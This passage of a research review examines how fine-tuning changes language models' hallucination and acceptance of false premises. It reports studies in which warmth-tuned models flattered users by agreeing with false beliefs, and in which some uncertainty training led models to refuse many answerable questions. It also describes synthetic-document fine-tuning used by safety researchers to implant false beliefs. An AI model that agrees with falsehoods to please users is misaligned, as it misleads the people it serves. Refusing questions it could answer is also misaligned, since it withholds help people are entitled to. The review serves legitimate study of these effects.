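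In their main experiment, Dang and colleagues made all the training facts of one kind unknown, such as every field of study, and kept the other three kinds known. After three epochs of SFT, accuracy on known facts of the affected kind was less than half that of a model trained only on known facts. Accuracy on the other kinds and on real Wikidata questions also fell, but by less. The damage can therefore occur in fewer than 50 epochs, although most of these results come from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

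The distribution of the unknown facts mattered more than their number. A small batch did severe damage if the training data included no known facts of the same kind, but much less if it included some. Fine-tuning a model on a list of new products, for example, might do more harm than you would expect from the list's length, because every fact in it is new.

To see how errors spread, the researchers rewrote their reasoning questions to keep either the wording or the meaning close to the original. Training on unknown facts lowered performance by 25.6 per cent on the original task, by 16.6 to 18.8 per cent on questions with similar wording, whether or not the meaning was the same, and by 5.9 to 6.7 per cent on questions with different wording. Similar wording could therefore explain some of the spread that Gekhman and colleagues attributed to a general habit, since their questions were all short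 and followed similar templates.

Dang and colleagues also found that models trained on unknown facts paid less attention to the person's name in the question, and that larger drops in attention went with more errors. When they added a penalty for changes in the attention layers' output, the model made fewer errors on the affected kind of fact and on the Wikidata questions. This suggests that the change in attention partly causes the errors.

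*Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion. It includes a mathematical proof that training on little-known facts can lead a model to ignore the subject's name and give a generic, plausible answer, even when it has stored the right one. In experiments on Llama 2 and Mistral models, fine-tuning on lesser-known facts reduced factual accuracy by 5 to 10 per cent, although all the facts had appeared in the base models' training text.

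A model that gives less weight to a name may also be worse at detecting that the name is invented. This is a plausible link between losing facts and accepting false premises, but none of these experiments tested it.

Ending fine-tuning with known facts can reduce the harm done by unknown ones. Dang and colleagues trained a model first on unknown facts and then on known facts, which made up 20 per cent of the data. Its accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and was higher than that of a model trained on the same data in random order. Even 5 per cent of known facts at the end helped substantially.

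### What counts as a hallucination here

Gekhman and Kaplan both define hallucination narrowly, as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. By this definition, an invented title for a nonexistent Montaigne essay is not a hallucination, because the model had no correct title to give before fine-tuning. Both groups also note that when the model answers wrongly, it may still store the fact but fail to retrieve it.

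The definition limits how well Kaplan and colleagues' evidence can test the imitation account. The model knew the answers to all their held-out questions, so answering was always appropriate. A model that had learned to answer every question, including those about nonexistent things, could still get a perfect score.

Training on a million of the random identifiers left the model's knowledge of real places almost intact, but it also gave the model a million examples of naming a country for an unfamiliar place. The model might therefore name a country for almost any made-up place. The researchers could test this by asking about new identifiers and new name-like places before and after fine-tuning, with prompts that allow "I don't know" as an answer. If the model named countries for these places more often after fine-tuning, imitation would explain the invented answers, even though interference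 explains the forgetting.

### Unfamiliar questions

Kang and colleagues come closer to this test because they studied how a model responds to questions it could not answer. Their models defaulted to the kind of reply that the fine-tuning data paired with unfamiliar questions.

They define the fallback, or "blind guess", as the single set of probabilities that, used for every question, gives the lowest total loss over the unfamiliar training examples. In SFT, this is the mix of replies attached to those examples. In their multiple-choice experiment, the answer was B for half of the unfamiliar questions and C for the other half. A model that gives B and C 50 per cent each on these questions has an average loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, half the ln 4 ≈ 1.39 it would have if it spread the probability evenly over all four letters.

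The published version of the paper repeats the trivia experiments with Mistral 7B and finds the same pattern as with Llama 2. These results are also easy to reconcile with those of Kaplan and colleagues, because unknown facts in the training data could both damage the model's existing knowledge through interference and set its default reply to unfamiliar questions.

Kang and colleagues found similar behaviour in models trained to judge whether an answer is correct. They balanced the familiar training examples between right and wrong answers, but made all the unfamiliar ones right. The model then tended to approve unfamiliar answers whether or not they were true. When the unfamiliar training answers were all wrong instead, the model tended to reject unfamiliar answers. Similarly, if nearly every unfamiliar premise in the fine-tuning data is true, a model may learn to treat unfamiliar premises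 as true by default. This is an extrapolation, because the models in the experiment were explicitly asked to judge answers.

The findings should apply best to questions about invented things, such as a made-up animal, because these are about as unfamiliar as a question can be. They are harder to apply to a false claim about something well known. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account covers entirely unfamiliar questions and that many real questions are partly familiar. The Montaigne question is one of the partly familiar ones.

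The researchers also fine-tuned each model on a single task, while an assistant is trained on a mix of many kinds of demonstration. Becker and colleagues have since varied the share of known claims in broader instruction data and tested the resulting models on false-premise questions.

### Training a small model on a larger model's answers

Schulman predicted that a small model would hallucinate more if it learned from the answers of a model with more knowledge. Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, tested this with Meta's original LLaMA models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Each model answered a set of trivia questions. The researchers kept the correct answers as demonstrations and replaced the wrong ones with "I don't know". They then fine-tuned one copy of the 7B model on the demonstrations made from its own answers and another copy on those made from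 the 13B model's answers.

Every factual answer in both sets was correct according to the trivia dataset, but the 13B model's set included answers that the 7B model was less likely to know. The table gives average results over five epochs on 17,524 new questions.

| Source of demonstrations | Wrong answers | Correct answers | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model | 704 | 7,043 | 9,777 |
| 13B model | 1,491 | 7,830 | 8,202 |

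Wee and Baghdadi report that wrong answers rose by an average of 125 per cent. The five increases averaged here ranged from 44 to 234 per cent, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The copy trained on the 13B model's answers attempted about 1,570 more questions on average, and the extra answers were split evenly between correct and wrong. Only about 9 per cent of the other copy's answers were wrong.

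The increase in wrong answers agrees with Schulman's prediction, but the experiment does not show that the mismatch in knowledge caused all of it. The 13B model could answer more questions, so its set probably contained fewer "I don't know" replies, and this alone could have made the 7B model less likely to abstain. A fairer comparison would require removing "I don't know" examples from the 7B model's own set until both sets had the same proportion of them. If the copy trained on the 13B model's answers still made more errors, the mismatch would be the more likely cause.

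## Experiments that fine-tune for tone, a specialist field or an implanted belief

Developers often fine-tune a working assistant, for instance to make it friendlier or better at medicine. Safety researchers also fine-tune models to believe something false, to study how the models then behave. Such training can change how readily a model accepts false premises, even though that isn't its purpose.

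### Warm and cold versions of the same model

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five assistants to sound friendlier: the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral Small, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and OpenAI's GPT-4o. All five were already instruction-tuned, so the experiment measures the effect of extra SFT on a finished assistant.

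The training data came from 3,667 ChatGPT replies in 1,617 conversations with real users. GPT-4o rewrote each reply in a warmer style, with more empathy and informal language, under instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. The researchers trained each model on the rewritten replies for two epochs, then compared it with its original version on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories.

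Each question came in several forms. In some, the user added a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." In others, the user mentioned a feeling, the importance of the question or their relationship with the model. The table shows how many percentage points higher the warm models' error rates were than the original models'.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models |
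|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These figures are averages over models and tests. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which fits some of the larger effects better than the typical one.

Ibrahim and colleagues also report that warm models were about 40 per cent more likely than the originals to affirm a user's false belief. This is a relative increase, so a model that used to affirm 20 false beliefs in every hundred would now affirm about 28. In the paper's example, a user who is feeling down thinks the Earth is flat. The original model replies that the Earth is a sphere, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

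Warmth training made the models less accurate in general, as well as more likely to agree with the user. Their error rate rose by about 7 percentage points even when the user expressed no belief, and a wrong belief added only about 4 points to that increase.

To check whether any fine-tuning would have had this effect, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a "cold" style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with changes ranging from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer. The researchers used the same settings for the warm and cold versions of the two open models, but GPT-4o needed a lower learning rate for its cold version. This is strong evidence that the style of the replies mattered, because the questions and the training procedure barely changed.

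Lost knowledge does not explain the errors well either. The warm models matched the originals on MMLU and school mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Shorter replies explained little of the difference in accuracy. Instructing three of the original models to be warm, without training them, also made them less accurate, though the effect was smaller and less consistent. The original models could evidently already adopt a warm manner that came with more errors, and fine-tuning made it their default.

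It remains unclear how well GPT-4o separated tone from content when it rewrote the replies. If the original reply was "No, the Earth is a sphere," a warm version might begin "I can see why it looks that way" and give the correction a sentence later. The warm version keeps the fact, but a model trained on many such replies may learn to open with agreement. The researchers compared 50 rewritten messages with the originals, and they acknowledge that their warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth.

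The tests also provide limited evidence about false premises, for two reasons. Ibrahim and colleagues excluded replies in which the model declined to answer, except on conspiracy theories, so their error rates do not show whether warm models say "I don't know" less often. And every question had a right answer, even when the user suggested a wrong one. A warm model might be even less willing to tell a user that the essay they are looking for does not exist, but the study did not test this.

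### Models fine-tuned for medicine and science

In a 2025 study of medical hallucinations, Kim, Jeong and colleagues found that medically specialised models hallucinated more often than general-purpose ones. The median share of answers without hallucinations was 51.3 per cent for the specialised models and 76.6 per cent for the general-purpose models.

The warm and cold models started from the same weights, so comparing them gives stronger evidence about the effects of fine-tuning than comparing separately released models. The general and medical models may differ in size, age and every stage of their training, so medical fine-tuning might explain little of the 25-point gap between them.

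In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) compared each of seven scientific models with a general model from the same family. They asked every model to write a 200-word paragraph on each of 2,500 scientific concepts, then to provide references supporting what it had written. The second request can lead models to invent attributions, because most of them had to produce the references from memory.

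To score the paragraphs, they broke each one into separate claims and checked how many a survey article on the subject supported. For the references, they looked up each title in Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications. Their citation score is

score = 2PR/(P + R)

where P is the share of the listed references that exist, and R is the number of existing references divided by 5, up to a maximum of 1. Both scores run from 0 to 1. The table gives the general model's result first, then the scientific model's.

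| General and scientific model | Supported claims | Citation score | References per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, OpenScholar 8B | 0.650 → 0.628 | 0.400 → 0.327 | 9.3 → 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SciLitLLM 7B | 0.652 → 0.598 | 0.250 → 0.212 | 8.0 → 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, SciLitLLM 14B | 0.667 → 0.604 | 0.323 → 0.278 | 5.7 → 5.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, S1-Base 8B | 0.671 → 0.605 | 0.274 → 0.164 | 12.5 → 5.9 |
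| Qwen3 32B, S1-Base 32B | 0.660 → 0.608 | 0.373 → 0.231 | 7.7 → 5.7 |
| Tulu 2 7B, SciTulu 7B | 0.627 → 0.632 | 0.059 → 0.013 | 1.1 → 0.2 |
| Tulu 2 70B, SciTulu 70B | 0.656 → 0.655 | 0.300 → 0.177 | 5.1 → 2.1 |

The citation score fell in all seven pairs, but a lower score does not always mean more invented references. A model that lists two references, both real, has P = 1 and R = 0.4 and scores 0.57, while a model that lists ten, five of them invented, has P = 0.5 and R = 1 and scores 0.67. SciTulu 7B almost never gave a reference of its own, so its very low score is weak evidence of how often it invented them.

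Other pairs are harder to explain this way. The two 14-billion-parameter models listed nearly the same number of references, but the scientific one still scored lower. S1-Base 32B gave no references for 304 of the 2,500 requests, while its general counterpart gave none for 3. Even if all 304 scored zero, S1-Base 32B's average on the remaining requests would be only about 0.26, compared with 0.373 for the general model.

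The drop in supported claims may depend on the kind of training. Abu Ahmad and colleagues list further training on scientific text before SFT for the SciLitLLM and S1-Base models, whose scores fell by 5 to 7 points out of 100. OpenScholar and the two SciTulu models had only SFT on scientific tasks, and their scores fell by about 2 points or hardly changed. This pattern is only suggestive because the developers also used different data and starting models, and Abu Ahmad and colleagues warn that they did not control for differences in training method or data.

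They also conclude that scientific models write more assertively while being less confident, as measured by their token probabilities. This is true of the two groups overall, but both changes occurred together in only two of the seven pairs, Qwen3 8B and Tulu 2 7B. The difference in wording was also small, with a median certainty of 4.84 for general models and 4.87 for scientific ones on a scale from 1 to 6. A model trained on papers could plausibly pick up their confident style, but these results only weakly support that idea.

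### Training a model to believe something false

Synthetic-document fine-tuning implants a belief by training a model on invented texts that treat a claim as true. To convince a model that Montaigne wrote an essay about photographs, for example, a researcher would describe a world in which the essay exists. Another language model would then write thousands of documents set in that world, such as library catalogues, lecture notes and reviews that mention the essay in passing. The researcher would train the model to predict this text, much as in base training. The text usually contains no user or question, unlike the demonstrations used in SFT.

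Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found that the method often implants what they regard as a genuine belief. A model that believes in the essay would naturally accept a question about it. More surprisingly, this training can also make a model accept invented things that the documents never mention.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, call this effect "reality drift". To measure it, they give the model a question and the start of an answer, such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is", where tavoxidine is a made-up name. They then compare the probabilities of the two possible continuations:

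p = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

If the model gives "real" a probability of 0.3 and "fictional" 0.1, then p is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. The researchers average p over several wordings and many names. The separation is the average for real things minus the average for invented ones, so a perfect score is 100 percentage points and a model that cannot tell them apart scores 0.

Their main experiments used documents describing a model with an unusual trait, such as a strong concern for animal welfare or a habit of promoting itself. Such documents often mention invented companies and products. The researchers trained each model in two ways. The usual method trains the finished assistant on the documents. The other, which they call grafting, trains the base model on the documents and adds the resulting weight changes to the assistant. The table shows averages over four traits.

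| Separation, in points | Original assistant | Documents trained into the assistant | Documents trained into the base model, then grafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, real and made-up things | 87.4 | 31.4 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3 14B, real things and famous fiction | 84.8 | 38.6 | 63.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, real and made-up things | 78.0 | 22.6 | 66.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, real things and famous fiction | 86.5 | 50.3 | 81.2 |

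After training by the usual method, Qwen gave Harry Potter a 55 per cent chance of being real, up from 1 per cent. The figure for the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, rose from 3 to 53 per cent. Grafting did much less damage, even though the grafted models gave the things in the documents at least as high a chance of existing.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) repeated the measurement on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. They trained 25 copies, each on documents about a single false claim, and tested them with 24 invented names and 24 real ones of the same kinds. The invented names included a novel called *Ashes of Corrindale* and a philosopher called Anselm Thrune. The separation between invented and real names fell from an average of 0.938 to 0.620, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

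Almost all of this change came from the invented names. The fine-tuned copies gave them an average probability of 0.343 of being real, compared with 0.008 for the original model. For real things, the average rose slightly, from 0.946 to 0.963. The training therefore made the model more likely to accept unfamiliar names as real.

Training harmed the separation for famous fiction far less than it did in the work of Nutter and colleagues, leaving it at 0.925. The documents may partly explain the difference. When Nutter and colleagues implanted five ordinary false claims in Qwen3 14B, the separation between real and made-up things fell from 87.3 to 67.4 points, a much smaller drop than with the documents about traits. The trait documents may mention more invented organisations, but neither study tested this by varying the number of invented names.

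The test is narrower than a user's question. It compares only two words, so it misses cases where a model would be more likely to reply "I don't know of it". It also uses a direct question about whether the thing exists. The PhantomBench results showed that a model can answer that kind of question correctly and still supply an answer when the wording assumes the thing exists. A model that already gives Anselm Thrune a one-in-three chance of being real seems likely to do even worse when a user asks for Thrune's main work, but these experiments did not test this.

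### What happens to unrelated beliefs

The evidence is mixed on whether training a model on false information makes it less confident about real things. The copies trained by Sutradhar and Roger remained as confident about real things as the original model. But Nutter and colleagues also used probes, which estimate from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true. Training the trait documents into Qwen3 14B lowered the probes' average for real things from 76 to 60 per cent, while the average for made-up things rose only from 45 to 50 per cent.

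Fine-tuning is more likely to change beliefs close to the training data. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on liberal and conservative conversations. The political shift was weaker on questions further from the training topics, but it still affected the models' results on a separate test of gender bias.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's other skills. In Nutter and colleagues' experiment with five false claims, the models' average score on knowledge, instruction-following and tool use fell from 78.9 to 63.6. Their preferences between pairs of items also became less consistent. With grafting, the average score was 78.1, so the false content alone does not explain the loss.

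Training on false documents may mainly change how a model responds to unfamiliar names, which would explain the answers to the real-or-fictional question. A model's earlier training data contains a great deal of text about Napoleon or penicillin, and a few thousand documents about something else do not outweigh it. That data contains nothing about Anselm Thrune, so the model falls back on a default. In the synthetic documents, nearly every unfamiliar name belongs to something that exists. The judging experiments by Kang and colleagues produced a similar default, since models that were shown only true answers to unfamiliar questions learned to approve unfamiliar answers. The probe results fit this explanation less well, because scores for real things fell more than scores for made-up ones rose.

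### When the same documents do less harm

Nutter and colleagues tested whether the order of training matters by building an assistant from a base version of Qwen3 14B. They trained it on a mixture of the animal-welfare documents and ordinary web text, then fine-tuned it on 200,000 examples of instructions, science and software tasks. The resulting model firmly treated the things in the documents as real, but its belief in other made-up things was only 5 points higher than that of a control model not trained on the documents.

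When the researchers instead trained the finished control model on the documents, the average probability it assigned to made-up things being real was 61 per cent. With grafting, it was 50 per cent. The version that had instruction tuning last was the least affected, although all three learned the same content. Either such documents have little effect on the base model, or the later fine-tuning restores the distinction between real and invented things. The grafted model still drifted considerably, which suggests that the later fine-tuning at least partly restored this distinction.

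Anyone who customises a finished assistant usually cannot use this order, because it means repeating the instruction tuning. An easier remedy is to put a marker at the start of each training document. The model learns to associate the documents with the marker, which users never include in their prompts. In Qwen3 14B, this cut the average belief in made-up things from 58.8 to 27.7 per cent. It also weakened the intended trait by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, so part of the improvement may be because the training had less effect overall.

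### Content, tone or fine-tuning itself

Fine-tuning alone does not seem to cause these problems. The cold models had as much training as the warm ones and did not get worse, and the assistant that learned the false documents before its instruction tuning could still tell real things from invented ones. Small models may be an exception, because the warm 8-billion-parameter Llama lost knowledge.

Tone is the best-supported cause in the warmth experiments, because the cold controls used the same conversations and an instruction to be warm had a similar effect without any training. Tone explains the scientific models' lower scores less convincingly, since their wording hardly changed. Those scores could come from interference between new and old facts, the way developers mixed their data, or something specific to each model. The comparison cannot separate these possibilities.

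The content of synthetic documents probably matters, since different sets of documents damaged the same model to different degrees, but its effect also depends on how and when the model learns it. Training a finished assistant on an equal number of documents about real but obscure things would help show whether false content causes the damage. If that assistant also became more likely to treat made-up names as real, the cause would be constant exposure to unfamiliar names presented as real. Otherwise, it would be the false content.

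One possible explanation for all three cases is that the model adopts the habits of whoever would have written the training text. A sympathetic friend avoids contradicting someone who is upset, a scientist supplies references, and the writer of a company announcement assumes the company exists. These habits are reasonable for a writer who knows the facts, but the model copies them without that knowledge, as in Gao's argument about imitation. This explanation fits the warmth results best. It is closer to a guess for the scientific models, since most of them listed fewer references after specialist training.

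Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on replies that are warm but honest, such as those of a skilled therapist who disagrees with a client. If this works, developers should not have to choose between a pleasant assistant and an accurate one. The researchers have not tested the idea, and they leave open whether a model can keep both qualities.

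## Experiments that train models to reject false premises

Ordinary training demonstrations seldom dispute a question, so the most direct remedy is to add demonstrations that do. Researchers have added corrections of false premises and answers to questions about invented terms. Others have kept the questions but removed from the answers any facts the base model does not know, expecting this to discourage guessing. Both approaches can raise the share of false premises a model rejects. A model can also reject more false premises by refusing more questions of every kind, so its results on questions without false premises matter just as much.

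### Two experiments from 2023

In *Won't Get Fooled Again*, Hu and colleagues trained several models on 1,187 pairs of FalseQA questions and tested them on another 687. The best was an 11-billion-parameter version of MACAW, which its developers had already fine-tuned to answer questions. It learned to begin each reply with "tricky question" or "true question", then explain the error or answer the question.

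After this training, MACAW detected most false premises, but it also labeled some ordinary science questions as tricky and answered them less well. Hu and colleagues largely fixed this by mixing a few ordinary questions into the training data, a method called data replay. Answer quality in the table is the overlap with reference answers, out of 100.

| Version of MACAW | False premises caught | Ordinary questions called tricky | Answer quality |
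|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.7% | 0.0% | 55.0 |
| 256 pairs | 81.3% | 23.9% | 23.9 |
| 256 pairs, with replay | 72.1% | 1.8% | 30.4 |
| All pairs | 88.8% | 12.6% | 32.3 |
| All pairs, with replay | 85.6% | 1.4% | 49.1 |

Ordinary science questions are an easy control because they look little like FalseQA's trick questions. A harder control is the set of sound questions that annotators made by changing a few words in the trick questions. On these pairs, the last version had a precision of 87.5 per cent and disputed about 12 per cent of the sound questions.

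Hu and colleagues conclude that the training activated knowledge the models already had. The small training set supports this conclusion, since 256 pairs could hardly have taught MACAW the facts behind 687 different test questions.

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) trained models to say whether they were sure of their answers, without using false premises in training. The researchers put each training question to the base model. They then added "I am sure" to the correct answer in the demonstration if the model had answered correctly, and "I am unsure" if it had not. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained this way refused 96.6 per cent of FalseQA's false-premise questions and 99.2 per cent of the NEC questions about invented things, compared with 18.4 and 20.6 per cent after standard SFT. However, the model gives an answer before it says whether it is sure, so a reply that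 counts as a refusal may still contain made-up information.

The high rates are also hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues left out the sound questions in both sets, which the models might have refused too. Another version of their method, which replaces the answers to unknown questions with phrases such as "It is not known", led the same LLaMA model to refuse 97.7 per cent of FalseQA's false premises. But in a test on simple factual questions outside the training topics, a model trained this way answered only 28.1 per cent and got 69.5 per cent of those right. That is about 20 correct answers per 100 questions, compared with 34 for the base model, so the training had taught the model to decline many questions it could have answered.

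Researchers still use this version. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) uses it because many other researchers had adopted it.

### Training on invented terms

Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel built a training set, HypoTermInstruct, using the same kind of questions as their benchmark. When a question contains an invented term, the example answer explains the real term and then states that the assistant has no information about the invented one. The researchers used three large models to write the answers, with instructions that labeled the invented term as unknown, and kept only answers that met the benchmark's three conditions.

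One test question is about what nanorobotics could do in medicine with "Nano-Sync Fusion Technology", which does not exist. A Gemma model trained on HypoTermInstruct described uses of nanorobotics such as drug delivery and medical imaging, then said it had no information about Nano-Sync Fusion Technology. The matching model without this training listed applications that combined the two.

The experiment isolates the effect of the data by comparing pairs of runs that differ only in their training mixture. The control mixture had 68,856 examples from seven public instruction sets. The other mixture was the same size, but 8,961 of its examples, or about 13 per cent, came from HypoTermInstruct. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel drew 100 random combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate and number of epochs. They used each combination to train the base and instruction-tuned versions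 of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B on both mixtures with LoRA, which gave 800 runs, or 400 matched pairs. The table shows the median change within pairs, in percentage points.

| Starting model | Invented-term score | Biography accuracy | MMLU | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | +0.19 | +0.39 | −0.26 | −1.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | +1.15 | +0.86 | −0.26 | −0.58 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | +24.95 | +0.69 | −0.35 | −2.29 |
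| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | +25.91 | +0.61 | −0.31 | −0.46 |

The paper's text gives different medians for the invented-term score than the table does, 2.2 points for Llama and 26.5 for Gemma. Pooling the base and instruction-tuned runs cannot explain the discrepancy, because a pooled median must lie between the two groups' medians. The text might be reporting differences between medians instead of medians of the paired differences. The table is the safer source because the abstract agrees with it and paired differences suit the design better. In both sets of figures, Gemma improved greatly and Llama very little.

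The drops in other scores were smaller than Gemma's gain but larger than the gain for the base version of Llama. The safety score, which measures how models handle harmful requests, fell in all four groups, but only the base models' drops were statistically significant. The drops on MMLU were significant in two groups. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel expect later safety training to restore the safety scores, but they did not test this.

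The training also improved ordinary factual writing only slightly, raising biography accuracy by less than a point. In one example, both models wrongly called the singer Liam Payne an actor. The control then invented film roles, while the model trained on HypoTermInstruct wrote a short biography without them. This example is not typical, because it comes from the pair of runs with the largest difference in score.

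### What changed inside these models

Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel also looked for the source of the new behaviour. They first used the logit lens, which turns the activity at each layer of a model into a prediction of the next token. They applied it to another pair of biographies of Payne, at the point where the text read "an English singer, songwriter, and". In both models, "actor" became more likely in the later layers. It became more likely still in the control's final layer, but the other model's final layers favoured "musician".

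The same late change might explain some of the lost accuracy. On a legal question, both models favored calling a president's order constitutional in their earlier layers. The control correctly switched to "not" in its last layer, but the model trained on HypoTermInstruct did not switch. The researchers present these cases as illustrations, and two examples are too few to show how common the pattern is.

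They then trained probes to distinguish real terms from invented ones. The probes were more accurate after fine-tuning, especially in later layers. This is some evidence that training strengthened an internal signal of unfamiliarity, as well as teaching the models a phrase.

The direction in the models' activity that separates real from invented terms was almost at right angles to the directions for safety and question difficulty, with average cosine similarities all within about 0.02 of zero. The researchers take this to mean that a model can learn to admit uncertainty without losing knowledge or its ability to recognise harmful requests. That may be true, but the measurement is weak evidence for it. Two random directions in a 4,000-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in size, so values near zero are expected for almost any unrelated pair.

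Finally, they compared the weights that LoRA added in the two mixtures. For Gemma, the main difference was in the weights that produce the attention layers' output. For Llama, nearly every set of weights differed. They suggest that Llama spread the new behaviour across too many weights and left less room for following instructions, which could explain its small gains. But with only two models, any other difference between Llama and Gemma could explain those gains equally well.

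### Removing facts the base model does not know

The experiments with unknown facts also suggest keeping ordinary instructions but changing the answers. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) had the base model write its own training answers to factual questions, with five human-written examples in the prompt. They kept the human answers for everything else.

The idea came from a small pilot study. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 7B on biographies the model had generated without retrieved documents, and another on biographies it had generated with them. The second set was much more accurate, with 55.4 per cent of its facts supported compared with 39.1 per cent in the first. Yet the copy trained on the second set was slightly less accurate, at 35.7 per cent compared with 37.9 per cent for the other copy, probably because that set contained facts the model could not produce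 by itself.

In the main experiment, with Llama 2 70B, the base model scored 53.1 per cent on biographies. Standard SFT lowered the score to 44.7 per cent, while FLAME's SFT stage scored 49.5 per cent, recovering a little over half of the loss. Standard SFT also made the biographies longer, with 21.1 correct and 26.8 incorrect facts each, compared with 15.3 and 13.5 for the base model, so some of the loss could come from the model attempting more detail.

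Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, kept the human answers but removed doubtful claims from them. Their method, UNIT, scores each token in a claim by comparing it with the alternatives the model considers likely:

token score = P(same meaning) / P(same meaning or contradictory)

claim uncertainty = 1 − the product of the token scores

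After "Montaigne was born in", a model might give "1533" a probability of 45 per cent, other years 15 per cent, and places 40 per cent. The token score excludes places because a birthplace would be a different kind of claim. The score for "1533" is therefore 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. If only the year is uncertain, the uncertainty of the whole claim is 0.25.

Wu and colleagues removed the most uncertain quarter of claims and had a language model rewrite the rest. They tried 16 combinations of model and training data, with two tests for each, and accuracy improved by 1 to 21 points in all 32 comparisons. The answers often became less informative, especially for Llama 3.1 8B.

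They also tried leaving the answers intact and adding a list of the claims the model was unsure about. The models partly learned to identify uncertain claims, but their lists did not reliably show which claims were false, scoring between about 49 and 55 per cent on a measure where guessing scores 50. Even the best possible cut-off on the uncertainty scores rarely gave a result above 65 per cent, so a large part of the problem is that models are often sure of false claims and unsure of true ones.

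Becker and colleagues test the base model's knowledge more directly. Their method, Recall Rewrite, breaks each human answer into claims and writes five questions about every claim that depends on factual knowledge. The base model answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if both of these conditions hold:

- At least two of the five questions receive an answer that supports the claim.
- No more than two receive an answer that contradicts it.

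Another model then removes the unknown claims and rewrites the answer, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains. For example, one human-written answer correctly gave dark matter's share of the matter in the universe as about 85 per cent, but Qwen3 4B gave 27 per cent all ten times, so the figure was removed. In 3,467 demonstrations from Open Assistant, a public collection of human-written conversations, the method removed about 21 per cent of the factual claims and turned 302 answers into refusals.

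The test of knowledge is imperfect. The method removed the claim that Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania in 1596, although seven of the model's ten answers supported it. The claim failed because three of the questions had each received one answer naming the wrong city. About a fifth of the removed claims had no contradicting answers and were removed only because too few answers supported them.

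Becker and colleagues compared the methods on the same model and instructions. They also tried Evidence Rewrite, in which the base model writes the answer and the researchers remove claims that Wikipedia does not support. The table covers the biography test and WildHalu, a set of questions about 500 real things, roughly half of which have no Wikipedia page.

| Training answers | WildHalu claims supported | Biography claims supported | Supported claims in biographies | Biographies refused |
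|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers (standard SFT) | 76.6% | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| FLAME | 73.0% | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
| UNIT | 81.2% | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 80.1% | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.2% | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

FLAME helped Llama 2 70B but not this 4-billion-parameter model, which probably makes more mistakes in the answers it writes for its own training. UNIT looks better than its position in the table, because it kept almost all the supported claims and cut unsupported ones by nearly a third without additional refusals. Recall Rewrite produced the most reliable biographies, but the model trained with it refused half the requests.

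### Varying only the share of known claims

These methods differ in many ways besides the facts they remove, so Becker and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment. They made three training sets with the same prompts, each containing 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The sets differed only in which factual claims the answers kept.

| Known claims among the factual claims | WildHalu claims supported | Biography claims supported | Biographies refused |
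|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.7% | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 78.7% | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 79.0% | 39.1% | 4 |

The number of refusals in training never changed, but the models refused anywhere from 4 to 214 biographies. One explanation is that when the training answers contain only claims the model knows, it can learn to answer when it knows the subject and refuse when it doesn't. This pattern is much weaker when the answers also contain unknown claims. Kang and colleagues found something similar when they placed "I don't know" replies at random instead of matching them to unfamiliar questions.

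The experiment supports the view that unknown facts encourage guessing in broad instruction data as well as in lists of bare facts. But the researchers used only one base model, and the answers with only unknown claims were shorter, averaging 12.6 claims compared with 16.5. The results for 50 and 0 per cent are also nearly the same, so a small share of unknown facts may cause most of the damage, or the damage may begin somewhere between 50 and 100 per cent.

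Neither removing unknown facts nor training on refusals seems to be enough on its own to make a model reject invented terms. UNIT removed uncertain claims, but its model refused only 37.7 per cent of the NEC questions about invented things, compared with 43.9 per cent after standard SFT. The models trained on 50 and 0 per cent known claims were also trained on all 302 refusals, yet they refused invented terms about as often as the standard SFT model did, and with lower precision. Refusal rates rose substantially only when the training set combined refusals with answers the base model could support.

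### Recognising a false premise or refusing more often

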